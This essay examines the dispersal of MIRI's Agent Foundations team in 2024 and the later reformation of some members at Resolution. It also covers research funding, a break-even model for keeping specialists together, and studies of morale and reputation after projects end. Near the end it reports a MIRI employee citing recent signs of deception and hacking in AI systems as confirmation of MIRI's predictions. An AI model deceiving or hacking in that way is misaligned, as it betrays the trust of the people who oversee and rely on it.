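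A shared vocabulary lets colleagues refer to a whole problem in one word. Abram Demski, who worked on MIRI's Agent Foundations team, studies "tiling". In *Understanding Trust*, a request for funding, he explained that a property of an AI system tiles if the system and its successors will keep it even when they are free to modify themselves. A reader of *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024) asked whether this meant something like high-fidelity copying. Demski replied that it mostly did, but that only some properties need to survive. He said the difficulty is in trusting something at least as intelligent as yourself, whose behaviour you can't predict in detail, rather than in copying the properties. The reader had nearly understood the definition but had missed the problem behind it. Demski corrected this in one reply, but someone who finds the work after the team has dispersed may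 have nobody to ask.

Failed attempts are easy to lose because researchers rarely write them up. The small MIRI group of 2022–23, which was in a hurry, had to rediscover a difficulty from MIRI's older research. When MIRI announced that its Agent Foundations team was leaving, one reader of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter wanted a postmortem of the team's work. A good postmortem would preserve a lot, because researchers can describe a dead end as precisely as a result. It would help less with deciding when to try again. An approach that once failed because the calculations were too laborious might work with today's AI tools, and somebody who had done those calculations by hand would be more likely to notice.

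Training newcomers depends on all of this knowledge and also takes time. In spring 2025 Demski ran a project on trust with four mentees through AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers join research projects. Two of them became co-authors of a paper he had drafted the year before. He recorded most of their meetings, hoping to publish videos explaining the agenda, but admitted in his *Understanding Trust Project Update* that he had proved bad at that part of the work. Making a record that strangers can use is a separate job from teaching four people in a meeting, and a good mentor may never get round to it.

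Finished results survive best. In 2025 Sam Eisenstat, a mathematician who has spent years at MIRI, published a theory called condensation, about how a learner should divide information into concepts. *Elementary Condensation*, whose author had come across the forty-page paper only the week before, summarises the theory's main claim, which is that any two agents that organise the same data well enough will agree on which concepts are in it. Demski had already written an introduction, *Condensation*, to make the theory better known. He followed it with *Condensation and Relevance*, which compares ordinary data compression to mashing information together and condensation to sorting it into separate droplets, so that a typical question needs only a few of them. This second post grew out of conversations with Eisenstat, which helped Demski get further with the theory than a stranger who had only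 the paper.

A team with a few months left should therefore spend some of that time writing about its dead ends and defining its terms, because its members will probably publish their best results anyway. Writing cannot replace mentoring, so somebody has to keep mentoring people if the field is to have new specialists.

### MIRI's Agent Foundations team after June 2024

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky set up and sponsored the Agent Foundations team within MIRI. As AI systems improved, both became less hopeful that this kind of work would produce significant results in time, and they turned to other priorities as part of MIRI's move into policy and communications. As alternatives to closing the team, MIRI's senior leaders considered changing what it worked on or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship. Under that arrangement, MIRI would handle the legal and financial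 administration, and the group would spend money that donors had given specifically for its research. AI Impacts already had a similar arrangement. According to MIRI, the leaders decided that it made most sense to part ways, and the team was to leave at the end of June 2024 and continue as independent researchers.

One commenter on the newsletter had written an open letter against the decision but never published it. After talking to the team, the commenter concluded that its members would be better off in their own organisation, where they could raise money, control their budget and choose their research, than in one that had lost hope in their work. The commenter had spent a few weeks trying to arrange fiscal sponsorship elsewhere and expected it to work for most of them, but said the team had not agreed on a leadership structure or an agenda.

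Another commenter didn't mind that and thought it better to help individuals collaborate than to push them towards a common plan. The members seem to have worked less as a unit than the word "team" implies. Much of what the field stood to lose was a set of separate projects run by people who talked regularly. Those are easier to keep going without a shared employer than a single large project would be.

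When Demski published *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* on 8 August 2024, he had been out of a job for a little over a month. The process that led to the decision had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, so the agenda was losing work before anyone left. Applications for grants and jobs took up more of his time. Several people inside and outside MIRI had told him to carry on with roughly the same research, and he planned to do so.

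Demski had not secured a grant, so he opened a page on Patreon, where supporters make regular payments to people whose work they like. He didn't expect it to become his main income, though he would have preferred that to justifying his research in grant applications. A commenter calculated that he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest level he then offered, which seems to have been $50 a month. At that level, a salary of $150,000 would take 250 people. Readers urged him to add more expensive levels, and somebody promptly signed up for one at $500. Demski also hoped to work more openly than he had at MIRI, where he thought secrecy had slowed research by depriving it of feedback.

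The rest of the team is hard to identify, as MIRI named only Scott Garrabrant "and others". *Logical Induction* (2016), whose main author was Garrabrant according to an older MIRI biography, describes a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. The method treats each statement like a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. An algorithm sets the share prices so that no trader with limited computing time and limited tolerance for risk can make unlimited profits, according to MIRI's *Research*. There is little public information about what Garrabrant did between leaving MIRI and joining his next team.

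Eisenstat, whose specialism overlaps with Garrabrant's, may never have fully left MIRI. He came from Google in 2017 (MIRI, 2017). MIRI's *Sam Eisenstat* describes his work on logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements that reasoning alone could settle. In May 2026 MIRI still listed him among its researchers, although it no longer listed Garrabrant or Demski. The listing may be out of date, but his funding also suggests a continuing connection.

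The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists that funding. The fund's evaluators advise the donor Jaan Tallinn on grants, and in 2025 they recommended $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program. Half was to go through MIRI and half through Ashgro, a charity that receives money for many small projects. The MIRI half looks close to the sponsorship that MIRI had decided against for the whole team a year earlier.

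The same round included two much smaller recommendations for the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), which supporters of the agenda had set up. These were $165,000 for technical research and $79,000 for algorithm design. The $244,000 total was about 0.7% of the $34.33 million recommended in the round, and would have paid for one researcher at $150,000 a year for a little over a year and a half.

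Soares and Bourgon, both of MIRI, were among the six evaluators on the round's main track. That track contributed $251,000 of the recommendation for Eisenstat and $43,000 of the recommendations for AFFINE. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcement doesn't break these sums down by evaluator, so they aren't evidence of what either man thought of the agenda by then.

Since then, AFFINE has contributed mainly to training. In 2026 it held a month-long seminar in the Czech Republic for thirty fellows, with Demski as one of the mentors. The organisers think that the field rewards work on well-defined problems and neglects open-ended research on its basic concepts. In its request for donations to prepare the next seminar, AFFINE proposed to pay its core team the minimum wage for two months. The organisers reported that participants had been very positive, which is encouraging but weak evidence,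 and a month is a short time to pass on judgement developed over years.

By September 2026, Gillen had announced a new agent foundations team at Resolution with Demski, Garrabrant, Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni, "in the spirit of" MIRI's old team. Only Demski and Garrabrant were certainly on the MIRI team in 2024. Eisenstat was a longtime colleague of theirs, though his formal position that year is unclear. Gillen had worked in Soares's small group at MIRI, and Hänni appears to have come from elsewhere.

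The new team's projects suggest that the research itself survived the two years quite well. One builds on Eisenstat's theory of condensation, another, on trust and legitimacy, continues Demski's work, and a third looks for better foundations for game theory, the mathematics of how agents respond to one another's choices. Eisenstat's and Demski's lines of work had both moved forward while the two had no shared team. Nobody can say whether they would have moved faster if MIRI had kept everyone together.

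### Resolution and the shortage of experienced people

Resolution, which first launched as Sequent, was founded by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Timaeus, a nonprofit research group. Its research directors report to one of the founders, Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist. Another founder, Daniel Murfet, had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to lead research at Timaeus, which studies alignment using a mathematical theory of how neural networks learn. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Agent foundations was on its list of promising areas from the start, alongside other work on game theory.

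Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given Resolution $160 million. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. Resolution said the process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. It also promised salaries well above what nonprofits and universities usually pay, though it won't match the shares that employees of leading AI companies receive.

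With this much money available, people have become scarcer than funding. Resolution stated that one of the bottlenecks to spending money on alignment is a shortage of experienced researchers who could join founding teams, and acknowledged that its own recruitment might make the shortage worse. In the summer of 2024, Demski had the experience but no grant. Two years later, a funder had made tens of millions of dollars partly conditional on finding enough people to hire. A director closing a team because nobody wants to fund it may want to consider how quickly that can change.

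The shortage also makes training more valuable, but Resolution doesn't currently plan to hire people who need a lot of mentoring. It worries that this will leave early-career researchers with fewer opportunities. Gillen's team intends to take interns and junior researchers after it recruits more experienced people. Until it does, most of its specialist knowledge will stay with a handful of people who could disperse again.

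### Should specialists stay together?

The unpublished open letter called for agent foundations researchers to be ready for a period of AI-assisted research. AI systems may become able to do much of the work of research before they become too dangerous to rely on. If so, alignment could advance quickly for a while, but only with people who already know which questions matter. Training a theorist might take longer than the period lasts.

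This argument looks stronger now than it did in 2024. Resolution cites AI models' recent progress in mathematics, including the disproof of a Paul Erdős conjecture about distances between points, but says the best human researchers still have better judgement about what to work on. Specialists are most useful while AI models are this capable and humans still have better judgement. If AI systems also learn good judgement, which Resolution says is possible, human specialists lose much of their advantage.

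Resolution isn't confident that automated research will work in time, partly because mistakes caused by poor judgement can be very hard to catch. Gillen joined partly to find out whether AI could speed up the team's research, and doesn't know how much it will help. He also worried that work on automation might make AI more powerful and leave less time, although his best guess is that Resolution will avoid this. He said that by joining, the team was not endorsing everything else at Resolution.

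A pause in AI development would be another reason to have a team ready. One commenter on MIRI's newsletter was surprised that an organisation campaigning for a pause wouldn't even act as the team's fiscal sponsor. A pause is useful because people can use the extra time, so MIRI should want someone working on the problems it thinks they will have to solve.

A MIRI staff member replied that MIRI still supported some alignment research and was open to more, including projects that would pay off only if a pause happened. The leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though the staff member thought it was good that the work existed. The explanation in the newsletter was that the research was too slow, but a long enough pause would remove that objection. MIRI's leaders must therefore also have doubted that the agenda would succeed with more time, thought a long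 pause unlikely, or preferred that somebody else support the work.

The value of having an existing team during a pause depends on how long the pause lasts. If rebuilding a team from its papers takes three years, it would use up 30% of a ten-year pause and all of a two-year one. An existing team is therefore most valuable in a short pause, but slow theoretical research is also least likely to finish in one. The case for keeping specialists is probably strongest for a medium-length pause, which is long enough to complete something important but not to train people first.

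Another commenter argued that the field should maximise the product of the time gained and the rate of progress on alignment. On that view, a year's delay achieves nothing if nobody does useful alignment work during it. This is a good argument for having some researchers ready, but not for preferring agent foundations over any other agenda that could use the same year.

Gillen thinks that his own field, agent foundations, is like most AI safety work in being unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and that delaying superintelligence is generally more important than technical research. He continues because he sees value in slowly adding to the knowledge that alignment will need. Someone who shares his priorities could reasonably conclude that he and his colleagues should work on delaying superintelligence instead.

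Whether to keep a team together after its agenda is wound down depends on what its members would achieve elsewhere. Hardly any of MIRI's researchers moved into its governance or communications work, and the people who advised Demski to carry on presumably thought he would achieve less in another job. A good machine-learning engineer has many useful alternatives, so it would be wasteful to keep a team of engineers waiting for an agenda to revive, but less wasteful to keep a few theorists.

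The field's small size is another reason for caution. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an online survey of alignment research, lists Eisenstat among the people in an area close to his theory of concepts and estimates that the area has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers. In an area that small, two or three departures could end the work.

Splitting specialists up can also have some benefit. Resolution hopes that ideas from agent foundations will help with methods for overseeing today's language models, and it thinks this kind of exchange happens fastest when researchers in different areas work in the same building. A team that works alone for many years may preserve its vocabulary while fewer and fewer outsiders understand it. At Resolution, the specialists can stay together and still have colleagues from other fields, but that option did not exist in 2024.

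### A break-even example

A funder deciding whether to keep a team together has to guess how likely anyone is to want the team later. Suppose, using invented figures, that keeping four people for two years costs $1.2 million, or $150,000 per person per year, and that there is a 20% chance of somebody reviving the agenda at the end of that time. In this example, the team will certainly be available then if it has stayed together, but has only a 50% chance of coming back together if it has dispersed.

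If the team disperses, the chance of having both a revival and a working team is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. If the funder keeps it together, the chance is 20%. The funder therefore pays $1.2 million for an extra 10 percentage points, which is worthwhile only if a reassembled team would be worth more than $1.2 million ÷ 0.1 = $12 million. In general, the break-even value is

V = C / (p × d)

where C is the cost of keeping the team, p is the chance of revival and d is the amount by which dispersal lowers the chance of reassembling the team.

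V is this team's value over the best replacement, minus the cost of employing it once the agenda revives. If a funder could train an equally good team for $5 million without a harmful delay, V is at most $5 million, and keeping the old team would cost more than it's worth. V could be much higher if newcomers would need several years and the work were urgent.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

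| Assumption | Original figure | Range | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of keeping the team | $1.2M | $0.8M to $2M | $8M to $20M |
| Chance of revival | 20% | 50% to 2% | $4.8M to $120M |
| Fall in the chance of reassembly | 50 points | 90 to 10 points | $6.7M to $60M |

The chance of revival matters most of the three assumptions because it is the most uncertain. It depends on other funders, on politics and on how fast AI improves, so reasonable people could disagree about it by a factor of ten or more. A funder can estimate the other two more closely, since it knows roughly what salaries cost and can ask the researchers what they would do if the money stopped. The break-even value is equally sensitive to proportional changes in all three, doubling if the cost doubles or if either of the other figures halves.

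In June 2024, someone as pessimistic as MIRI's leaders might have put the chance of the agenda's revival at 2%. The new team at Resolution doesn't prove that estimate wrong, because unlikely things sometimes happen. People are also more likely to write about an agenda that came back than one that disappeared.

The MIRI case is better evidence of how much harm dispersal does. At least two and perhaps three members of the 2024 team are together again, although nobody paid to keep the whole group in one place. This suggests that a 50-point fall may be too high an estimate for committed theorists with few attractive alternatives. If the fall is only 10 points, the team has to be worth $60 million. But Demski and Eisenstat had found money to continue their research in the meantime, and it would probably have been harder to bring them back after two years in unrelated jobs.

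The example also treats the team's research during the two years as worthless. If that research is worth half of what it costs, the net cost falls to $0.6 million and the break-even value to $6 million. If it is worth its full cost, the funder should keep the team whether or not a revival is likely. But if the four people's work in other jobs would have been worth $1 million more than it cost, the effective cost of keeping them rises to $2.2 million and the break-even value to $22 million.

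A funder can also let a team disperse and pay its members to stay in touch. Suppose that $200,000 would cover regular meetings, a joint project and a written account of the team's dead ends, and would raise the chance of reassembling the team from 50% to 70%. If the agenda has a 20% chance of revival, this is worthwhile if the reassembled team would be worth more than $5 million. Paying full salaries instead would cost another $1 million and raise the chance from 70% to 100%, which is worthwhile only if the team would be worth more than about $16.7 million. If its value would be between those two figures, the funder should pay only for the members to stay in touch.

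## Morale and reputation after an agenda ends

Researchers' morale and reputation depend partly on how their agenda ended. Morale affects whether they stay in the field, and reputation affects who will hire or fund them. Regular meetings will do little for a dispersed team if its members no longer want to do the work or if nobody trusts them to do it well.

### Four meanings of low morale

When people say that morale is low, they may mean that researchers are grieving for the project, doubting their own ability, distrusting the leaders, or losing hope that anyone can solve the problem. The same person can feel all of these at once, but each needs a different remedy.

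People can grieve the loss of work they valued, even when it was going well. *Grief over entrepreneurial failures* (Shepherd, Williams and colleagues, 2016) retells the case of Dana Harris, who loved his work on sonar software for guided-missile destroyers in the 1980s. Budget cuts ended the project after the Cold War. Harris struggled to motivate himself for other projects and left the defence industry, and twenty years later he still clearly remembered the sense of loss.

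Interviews in the same chapter illustrate self-doubt and distrust. One manager at a German technology company was embarrassed to face the production staff after his project failed, because his group was among the most educated in the company and everyone knew the group had got things wrong. Another manager there tried to improve a project that his superiors then abandoned. He decided he was "only a minor cog" and that the result would have been the same if he had taken it easy.

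Pessimism about the problem is the belief that nobody is likely to solve it in time. It matters more in AI safety than in ordinary engineering, where a company that gives up on a machine seldom concludes that nobody can build it. This pessimism can be hard to tell from self-doubt. A theoretical physicist whose calculations didn't fit the data told Shepherd and colleagues that he worked as many hours as before but with less drive, and had begun to wonder whether it all made sense. He could have been doubting himself, the project or the whole approach.

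A new assignment with interesting problems and good colleagues may be enough for a researcher to recover fairly quickly from grief over a lost project. Shepherd and colleagues explain this grief using self-determination theory, according to which people need to feel competent, have some choice in what they do and feel connected to others. They expect more grief the further the next project falls short of the lost one in meeting these needs.

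Self-doubt may take longer to fade, because a researcher who moves far from their previous work will probably start slowly and could take this as proof that they were never any good. Distrust may fade under new leaders but is unlikely to under the same ones. A new assignment helps least with pessimism about the problem, because someone who thinks nobody will align advanced AI in time has just as much reason to think so after changing projects. New evidence might help, as might work that could be useful even if alignment remains unsolved, such as slowing AI development. The pessimist may also be right, so a manager shouldn't treat the belief as just a bad mood.

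People can work well without much hope, as Gillen does in agent foundations, but pessimism can also change what they choose to work on. In the dialogue about the MIRI group of 2022–23, one interviewer worried that people who find alignment theory hopeless end up doing machine-learning research that mainly makes AI more capable, because progress is easier there.

### What people at MIRI have said

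The public evidence about morale at MIRI is a handful of personal accounts, which can't establish how the whole staff felt. When Soares handed over the job of chief executive in 2023, he wrote that morale had been low in recent years and that he, at least, had not seen many hopeful paths. When a reader asked about this, Soares's successor, Bourgon, suggested several causes. Most people at MIRI were pessimistic about humanity's chances, and the situation had felt worse to them over the past few years. Soares and Yudkowsky had lost hope in the research directions they had thought most promising and had found no replacements. Both also showed their despair openly, which Bourgon thought had been rough on the organisation.

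Bourgon attributes the low morale mostly to pessimism and partly to how the leaders behaved. He considered himself better suited than Soares to some parts of managing people and hoped to "rally the troops" more successfully. A new chief executive could change how leaders talked to staff, but that would not give anyone a promising research direction. There seems to be no public evidence on whether morale improved after he took over.

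The reader wasn't satisfied and asked why MIRI thought open despair worked better than good morale. One person replied that Soares and Yudkowsky were showing what they really believed. Another reply was that people had become blunt only after optimists repeatedly failed to engage with the arguments. These replies defend the leaders' sincerity but don't address the effect on staff, and a leader can be honest about poor odds while still choosing how often to mention them.

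Kwa's testimony, in the dialogue by Bird Concept and colleagues, is more about motivation and mentoring. He joined because Hebbar impressed him and he thought Hebbar's collaboration with Soares had a small chance of a very large success. He recalled that Soares became visibly distressed when he thought the group had misunderstood something. Kwa believed this taught the group to disagree less, and he kept many of his own objections to himself.

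Kwa was frustrated by the lack of concrete problems and asked Soares what other research he would approve of. They came up with two ideas, one of which was to understand how neural networks transfer style. Kwa worked on them on and off for a few months without much progress, then learned that Soares wasn't very excited about either. Soares gave his own account in the same dialogue. Kwa said he felt annoyed or angry but not very resentful, because Soares had acted reasonably given his own views.

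Some of the problems that lowered Kwa's morale had fairly simple remedies. He would have preferred a short meeting every week to one intensive week in every six, though Soares had said weekly meetings would demand more of him. Kwa also wanted someone with more research experience on the project, where nobody but Barnett had more than a year and a half. He concluded that the area was unforgiving, not that he was bad at research. He also thought that the group had learned very little from the ideas it abandoned, and that people should have a few years' experience before trying something similar. Given those conclusions, it was sensible for him to change work.

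Moving to a different agenda would have been less sensible for Demski, who was tired of his working conditions but still cared about the research. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, he wrote that highly secretive work had left him feeling somewhat burned out. People at MIRI had always assumed that a good enough result would lead to something, but he was never sure what. The decision about his team's future then took up months of his research time. After a month without a job, he mostly stopped worrying about funding, for his "own sanity & happiness", and went back to the same research.

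### Quick and drawn-out endings

A study of engineers suggests that drawn-out decisions like the one Demski described are bad for morale, although people may learn more from them. In *How Does Project Termination Impact Project Team Members*, Shepherd, Patzelt and colleagues (2014) examined eight energy and electricity engineering projects that subsidiaries of one multinational company had ended. The projects had budgets from $750,000 to $140 million and teams of 3 to 200 people. Their research included 28 interviews with top managers, project leaders and team members.

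Warnecke's doctoral dissertation, *Emotions and learning from terminated R&D projects* (2013), is based on the same research and compares four of the projects in detail. Two ended slowly. In one of these, managers planned in January to run the project down gently, discussed a harder stop in March and completed it in September. The other two ended abruptly, and one project leader received his next assignment two hours after his project stopped.

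Warnecke and a second researcher used the interviews to rate how strong each person's negative emotions were and how much each had learned. The table counts the people they rated high or medium-high.

| High or medium-high | Drawn-out endings (6 people) | Quick endings (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotions | 6 | 1 |
| Learning | 6 | 1 |

Only one engineer was upset after his project ended quickly, and he had to move his family to another continent for his next post. Engineers whose projects ended slowly spoke of a "creeping death". According to Warnecke, losing the project bothered them less than being stuck on a problem that no longer mattered. They enjoyed solving engineering problems, and most felt better as soon as they had a new one.

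The engineers who moved on at once had little time to think about what had gone wrong. One regretted that he couldn't record the lessons of his project before starting the next, and another planned to run future projects in exactly the same way. Engineers whose projects ended slowly learned from the failure as it happened. Warnecke attributes this mainly to the extra time, while Shepherd and colleagues add that negative emotions motivated people to make sense of the experience. There were too few projects to separate the two explanations.

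A more serious weakness of the comparison is that both slow projects belonged to one subsidiary and both quick ones to another. The head of the first subsidiary saw failure as a chance to learn, and his staff had a database of lessons from past projects. The head of the second personally made every decision to end a project and insisted that no project had ever failed. When the interviewer mentioned one he had cancelled, he replied that it had never really become a project. These attitudes may explain the difference in learning more than speed does. The ratings are also subjective, and the one engineer in the quick group with a medium-high rating for learning said that his way of running projects wouldn't change much.

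It isn't clear that the engineers cared so little about losing their projects. One member of a slow project said it was painful that his efforts suddenly no longer counted after three years of stressful work. Warnecke cites this as a reaction to delay, but Shepherd and colleagues use the same words in their 2016 chapter as an example of grief. They also describe a manager at the company who "fell into a true hole" when his project ended after two and a half years, and who thought the strain might have caused his slipped disc.

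Alignment researchers may find a quick ending harder than these engineers did. The engineers stayed with their employer and went straight to another project of a kind they liked. A theorist whose team closes can lose their job, their colleagues and any paid opportunity to do theory on the same day. A director might get the benefits of both approaches by deciding quickly, then paying people for a month or two to write up what they learned and look for work. This is only a reasonable guess, because neither of the quickly ended projects in the comparison gave people that time.

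How people think about a failure afterwards also affects how they recover. In 2011 Shepherd, Patzelt and Marcus Wolfe published a survey of 257 scientists in Germany, in areas such as pharmacy, zoology and ageing. Fradera describes the results in *Too much focus on 'learning from failure' can make us unhappy* (2012). The scientists reported how much they had learned about running projects and treating colleagues whose work was in trouble, how they had coped, and whether they had negative feelings, such as disappointment or wanting to avoid people from the project.

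Scientists who often went over the events leading up to the failure learned more, but their negative emotions were stronger the longer ago the failure was. Those who kept their minds on other things felt better but didn't learn more. Those who deliberately switched between the two did best. They learned more, and their negative emotions were weaker the longer ago the failure was. *Moving forward from project failure* (Shepherd et al., 2014), a reprint of the study, argues that researchers who look only at learning will overstate the benefits of dwelling on a loss.

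Scientists who had stronger negative emotions after a project failed were less attached to their employer, which may matter for retention. The leader of one large mechanical engineering project told Shepherd and colleagues that almost all of his team had left the company in frustration within a year of the project's failure. Scientists who thought their organisation treated failure as normal had milder negative emotions, but this offers limited protection. A biologist who found failures unsurprising still had no energy after a year and a half of experiments disproved his hypothesis.

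The survey relied on the scientists' own reports, and it seems to have compared people with recent failures to people with older ones, without following anyone over time. People who cope well may also be better at switching their attention. Still, the results are a reason to give a postmortem an end date, so that a team can examine what happened and then work on something else.

In *Managing negative emotions from entrepreneurial project failure*, Patzelt, Gartzia and colleagues studied 112 pairs of managers and employees involved in failed projects and found that supportive leadership can limit the harm that negative emotions do to later work. A researcher who leaves an organisation when its agenda ends may have no manager during the worst months, and may not have one afterwards either if they apply for independent grants.

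### Reputation of researchers, organisations and agendas

A researcher's reputation is what others expect of that person's future work. An organisation's reputation is how far people trust it to choose and run research well and to treat its staff and donors well. An agenda's reputation is how useful people think further work on it would be. When an agenda ends, one of these reputations can suffer without the others suffering. For example, MIRI's leaders lost hope in agent foundations, but people at MIRI still advised Demski to continue his research.

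An agenda may fail because the problem was too hard, the leaders made a bad bet, or the researchers did weak work. Only weak work should lower an outside employer's opinion of the researchers, but the employer may not know why the agenda failed.

Bayes' rule, which describes how to update a probability on new evidence, shows how much the employer should infer:

odds after failure = odds before × (chance of failure if strong ÷ chance of failure if weak)

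Suppose, with invented figures, that an employer initially thinks a researcher is equally likely to be strong or weak. If strong researchers fail at a very hard problem 90% of the time and weak ones 98%, a failure lowers the probability that this researcher is strong only from 50% to about 48%. If the problem is easier, and strong researchers fail 20% of the time and weak ones 70%, a failure lowers it to about 22%.

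Most attempts to solve a central problem in alignment will probably fail regardless of who makes them, so a failure is weak evidence about the people involved. The evidence is even weaker if the leaders' forecasts or strategy had changed and they would have ended the agenda however good the work was. Employers who don't know how hard the problem was may judge the researchers too harshly.

### How scientists treat mistakes

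Nobody has measured what a wind-down does to alignment researchers' reputations, but there is good evidence on scientists who have had a paper retracted. *The Retraction Penalty*, by Lu, Jin and colleagues, compared these scientists' other papers with closely matched papers by people without a retraction. Citations to each of their earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9% a year. The loss affected papers published up to a decade earlier, including some only distantly connected to the retracted one through the author's own citations. Scientists who had reported the error themselves saw no such loss.

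*The career effects of scandal* (Azoulay et al., 2017) separates fraud and misconduct from honest mistakes. Eminent scientists suffered more than less distinguished ones after retractions for misconduct, but the study found no evidence of a difference in stigma between the two groups after honest mistakes. Azoulay et al. considered the reaction to retractions consistent with people inferring that a scientist's work had been mediocre all along.

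*The Reverse Matthew Effect* (Jin, Jones and colleagues, 2018) found that after a retraction, eminent co-authors lost few citations to their earlier work, while less eminent ones lost substantially more, especially if they had worked with someone eminent. A plausible reason is that readers already know a lot about the famous author and so blame the others. This doesn't contradict Azoulay's result, which compares authors of different status across separate retractions, while Jin and colleagues studied how co-authors share the blame for the same one.

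Junior alignment researchers often work under someone well known, so outsiders may blame them, rather than the leader, when an agenda fails. A leader can reduce this risk by stating publicly who decided to end the agenda and why. Soares admitted that he didn't know why MIRI's 2017 project had failed, which was honest but left outsiders free to suspect that the researchers were at fault.

A wind-down should still do less damage than a retraction. After a retraction, readers can't rely on the published result, and if there was misconduct, they also have reason to doubt the author's honesty. A wind-down needn't cause either problem. If MIRI published a correct proof in 2016, the proof remained correct after the leaders lost interest in the agenda. Scientists who reported their own errors kept their citations, so researchers with no error to report should have even less to fear.

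The comparison has limits. Scientists who report their own errors may be more careful in general, so it may not be the reporting that protects them. These studies also measure citations, while displaced researchers worry about jobs and grants. And most of the scientists had earlier work for readers to judge, whereas the failed agenda may be the whole record of someone in their first job.

### Published, secret and strategic endings

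Employers can judge researchers most fairly when the researchers publish their negative results. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple probes had beaten its sparse autoencoders, and gave enough detail for Marks to dispute what the result meant. An employer could see that the experiment was careful, whatever they thought of the conclusion. The result hurt the reputation of sparse autoencoders much more than the team's. But the team was already well known and had a secure employer, so its experience may not be typical.

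Kwa was equally open, though he had much less to fall back on. He said he was underwhelmed by his group's output and, in the same dialogue, invited experienced researchers to work with him. METR later hired him, so his honesty evidently didn't rule him out, though this doesn't prove that it helped.

Researchers whose work was secret are much harder to judge. Employers who can't read it, as with most of MIRI's 2017 project, have to rely on references and the person's earlier work. Kmett was already known in the Haskell world, but a recent graduate would have had little to show.

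Secrecy also hides who someone has worked with. *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers* (2023) cites earlier research suggesting that the quality of someone's co-authors is an important signal of their potential, especially early in a career. It also notes that scientists tend to find new collaborators among their co-authors' former co-authors. Researchers on a secret project get neither benefit unless their colleagues recommend them privately. A small part of the pivot penalty may already come from readers not knowing a newcomer's work, and secrecy can only increase that part.

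One of Kwa's interviewers had heard former MIRI employees complain that managers asked them to build part of something without explaining its purpose. This account is second-hand, and Kwa said his own group was in a different situation. But anyone who had worked like that would struggle to explain to an employer why the work was worth doing, even after MIRI allowed them to talk about it.

Members of Kwa's group needed Soares's approval to share his ideas, but not to share their own, and they often couldn't easily tell the two apart. After a year without impressive results, Kwa was less worried about sharing most of the work. An organisation that does secret work could agree with its staff at the start on what they may say about it later, and review the restrictions when the project ends. It could also let an outside researcher read the work in confidence and act as a reference for the staff.

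A team's reputation should suffer least when an organisation cuts it for strategic reasons and outsiders believe that explanation. MIRI closed its Agent Foundations team because of its judgement about the agenda and how fast AI is advancing, and Demski and Garrabrant still had their published work. Resolution hired both, which suggests that people who knew the field didn't hold the closure against them.

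Employers may be more suspicious of researchers who were let go when the organisation kept others from the same team, because they will assume that it kept the best. Organisations also have reason to call a decision strategic when it was partly about performance, since this is kinder and may avoid a dispute. A specific public account of the team's results would therefore be more convincing than only calling the decision strategic.

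### Donors' questions to MIRI

An organisation that changes direction several times has to persuade donors that its judgement is still good. During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, one reader asked for a list of its outputs and budgets over several years. The reader accepted that some research might be too dangerous to describe, but thought MIRI could at least give the general type of project, the hours spent on it and whether it was still active.

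A MIRI employee replied that MIRI did publish some outputs and budget figures. The employee said it didn't publish complete ones because it wanted the freedom to try unusual projects, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one in detail, and not because it wanted secrecy. The employee added that donors who wanted to buy a specific, known product should give MIRI less money.

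The reader replied that many other charities change direction and still explain their results to donors. They asked which projects had succeeded and how MIRI could tell, which failures had been reasonable bets at the time, and how well the team could be expected to carry out future work given its record. These are good questions because a team's flexibility is only worth funding if the team chooses its projects well.

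The employee, now giving a personal opinion, counted the Agent Foundations team and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as clear successes. The employee thought a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right decision, though it had produced essentially nothing. In the employee's view, smaller and clearer projects had succeeded more often, and projects had a chance only when someone with an ambitious vision was in charge. The employee also thought MIRI had estimated its chances of success well, but couldn't offer outsiders a way to judge its next projects because MIRI planned to try things it had never done before.

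A failed project can still have been a good bet, since a bet with a 10% chance of a very large benefit will usually fail. But a donor can't check this without knowing what MIRI thought the chances were beforehand. If MIRI recorded its estimates before starting projects and published them when the projects ended, donors could see whether MIRI was as well calibrated as the employee believed. MIRI could do this even for secret research, because an estimate needn't reveal the idea.

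Another critic questioned MIRI's basic case. Yudkowsky had once doubted that neural networks would lead to powerful AI, and the critic asked why his conclusions about the danger had hardly changed even though they had since done so. The employee answered that the argument had never depended on how AI was built. In chess, for example, it is hard to predict a strong program's next move but easy to predict that it will beat you. The critic later admitted misremembering some important details of past exchanges with Yudkowsky and another MIRI staff member, but the question doesn't depend on those details.

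A third person accepted that advanced AI might be hard to make safe, but pointed out that MIRI had made the much more specific claim that AI would very probably kill everyone. To support that claim, MIRI needed to predict how real systems would behave, so its record of predictions was relevant. The employee disagreed and thought that recent signs of deception and hacking in AI systems had confirmed some of MIRI's main predictions.

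Donors could reasonably trust MIRI's judgment about the danger from AI but not about which research would help, or the other way round. Its failed research is evidence mainly about how well it chose what to work on. The results may fit MIRI's view that alignment is very hard, but a poor choice of methods would have produced the same failures.

The record that this reader wanted would also help MIRI's former researchers. If MIRI published what each project attempted, why it ended and who decided to end it, employers would have less reason to guess. Keeping this private may give an organisation more freedom to choose its next project, but people who have left don't benefit from that and still have to explain what they did there.

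## How transition funding affects who stays in the field

Even researchers who can explain a failed project to employers need income until they get an offer. Transition funding supports them between positions. It can come from the old employer, a foundation or another charity, and its conditions affect where they go next.

### Kinds of transition funding

Severance is money an employer pays when it ends someone's job. The researcher normally owes no work in return and keeps the money after finding a new job, so it can support a move to any job, including one outside the field.

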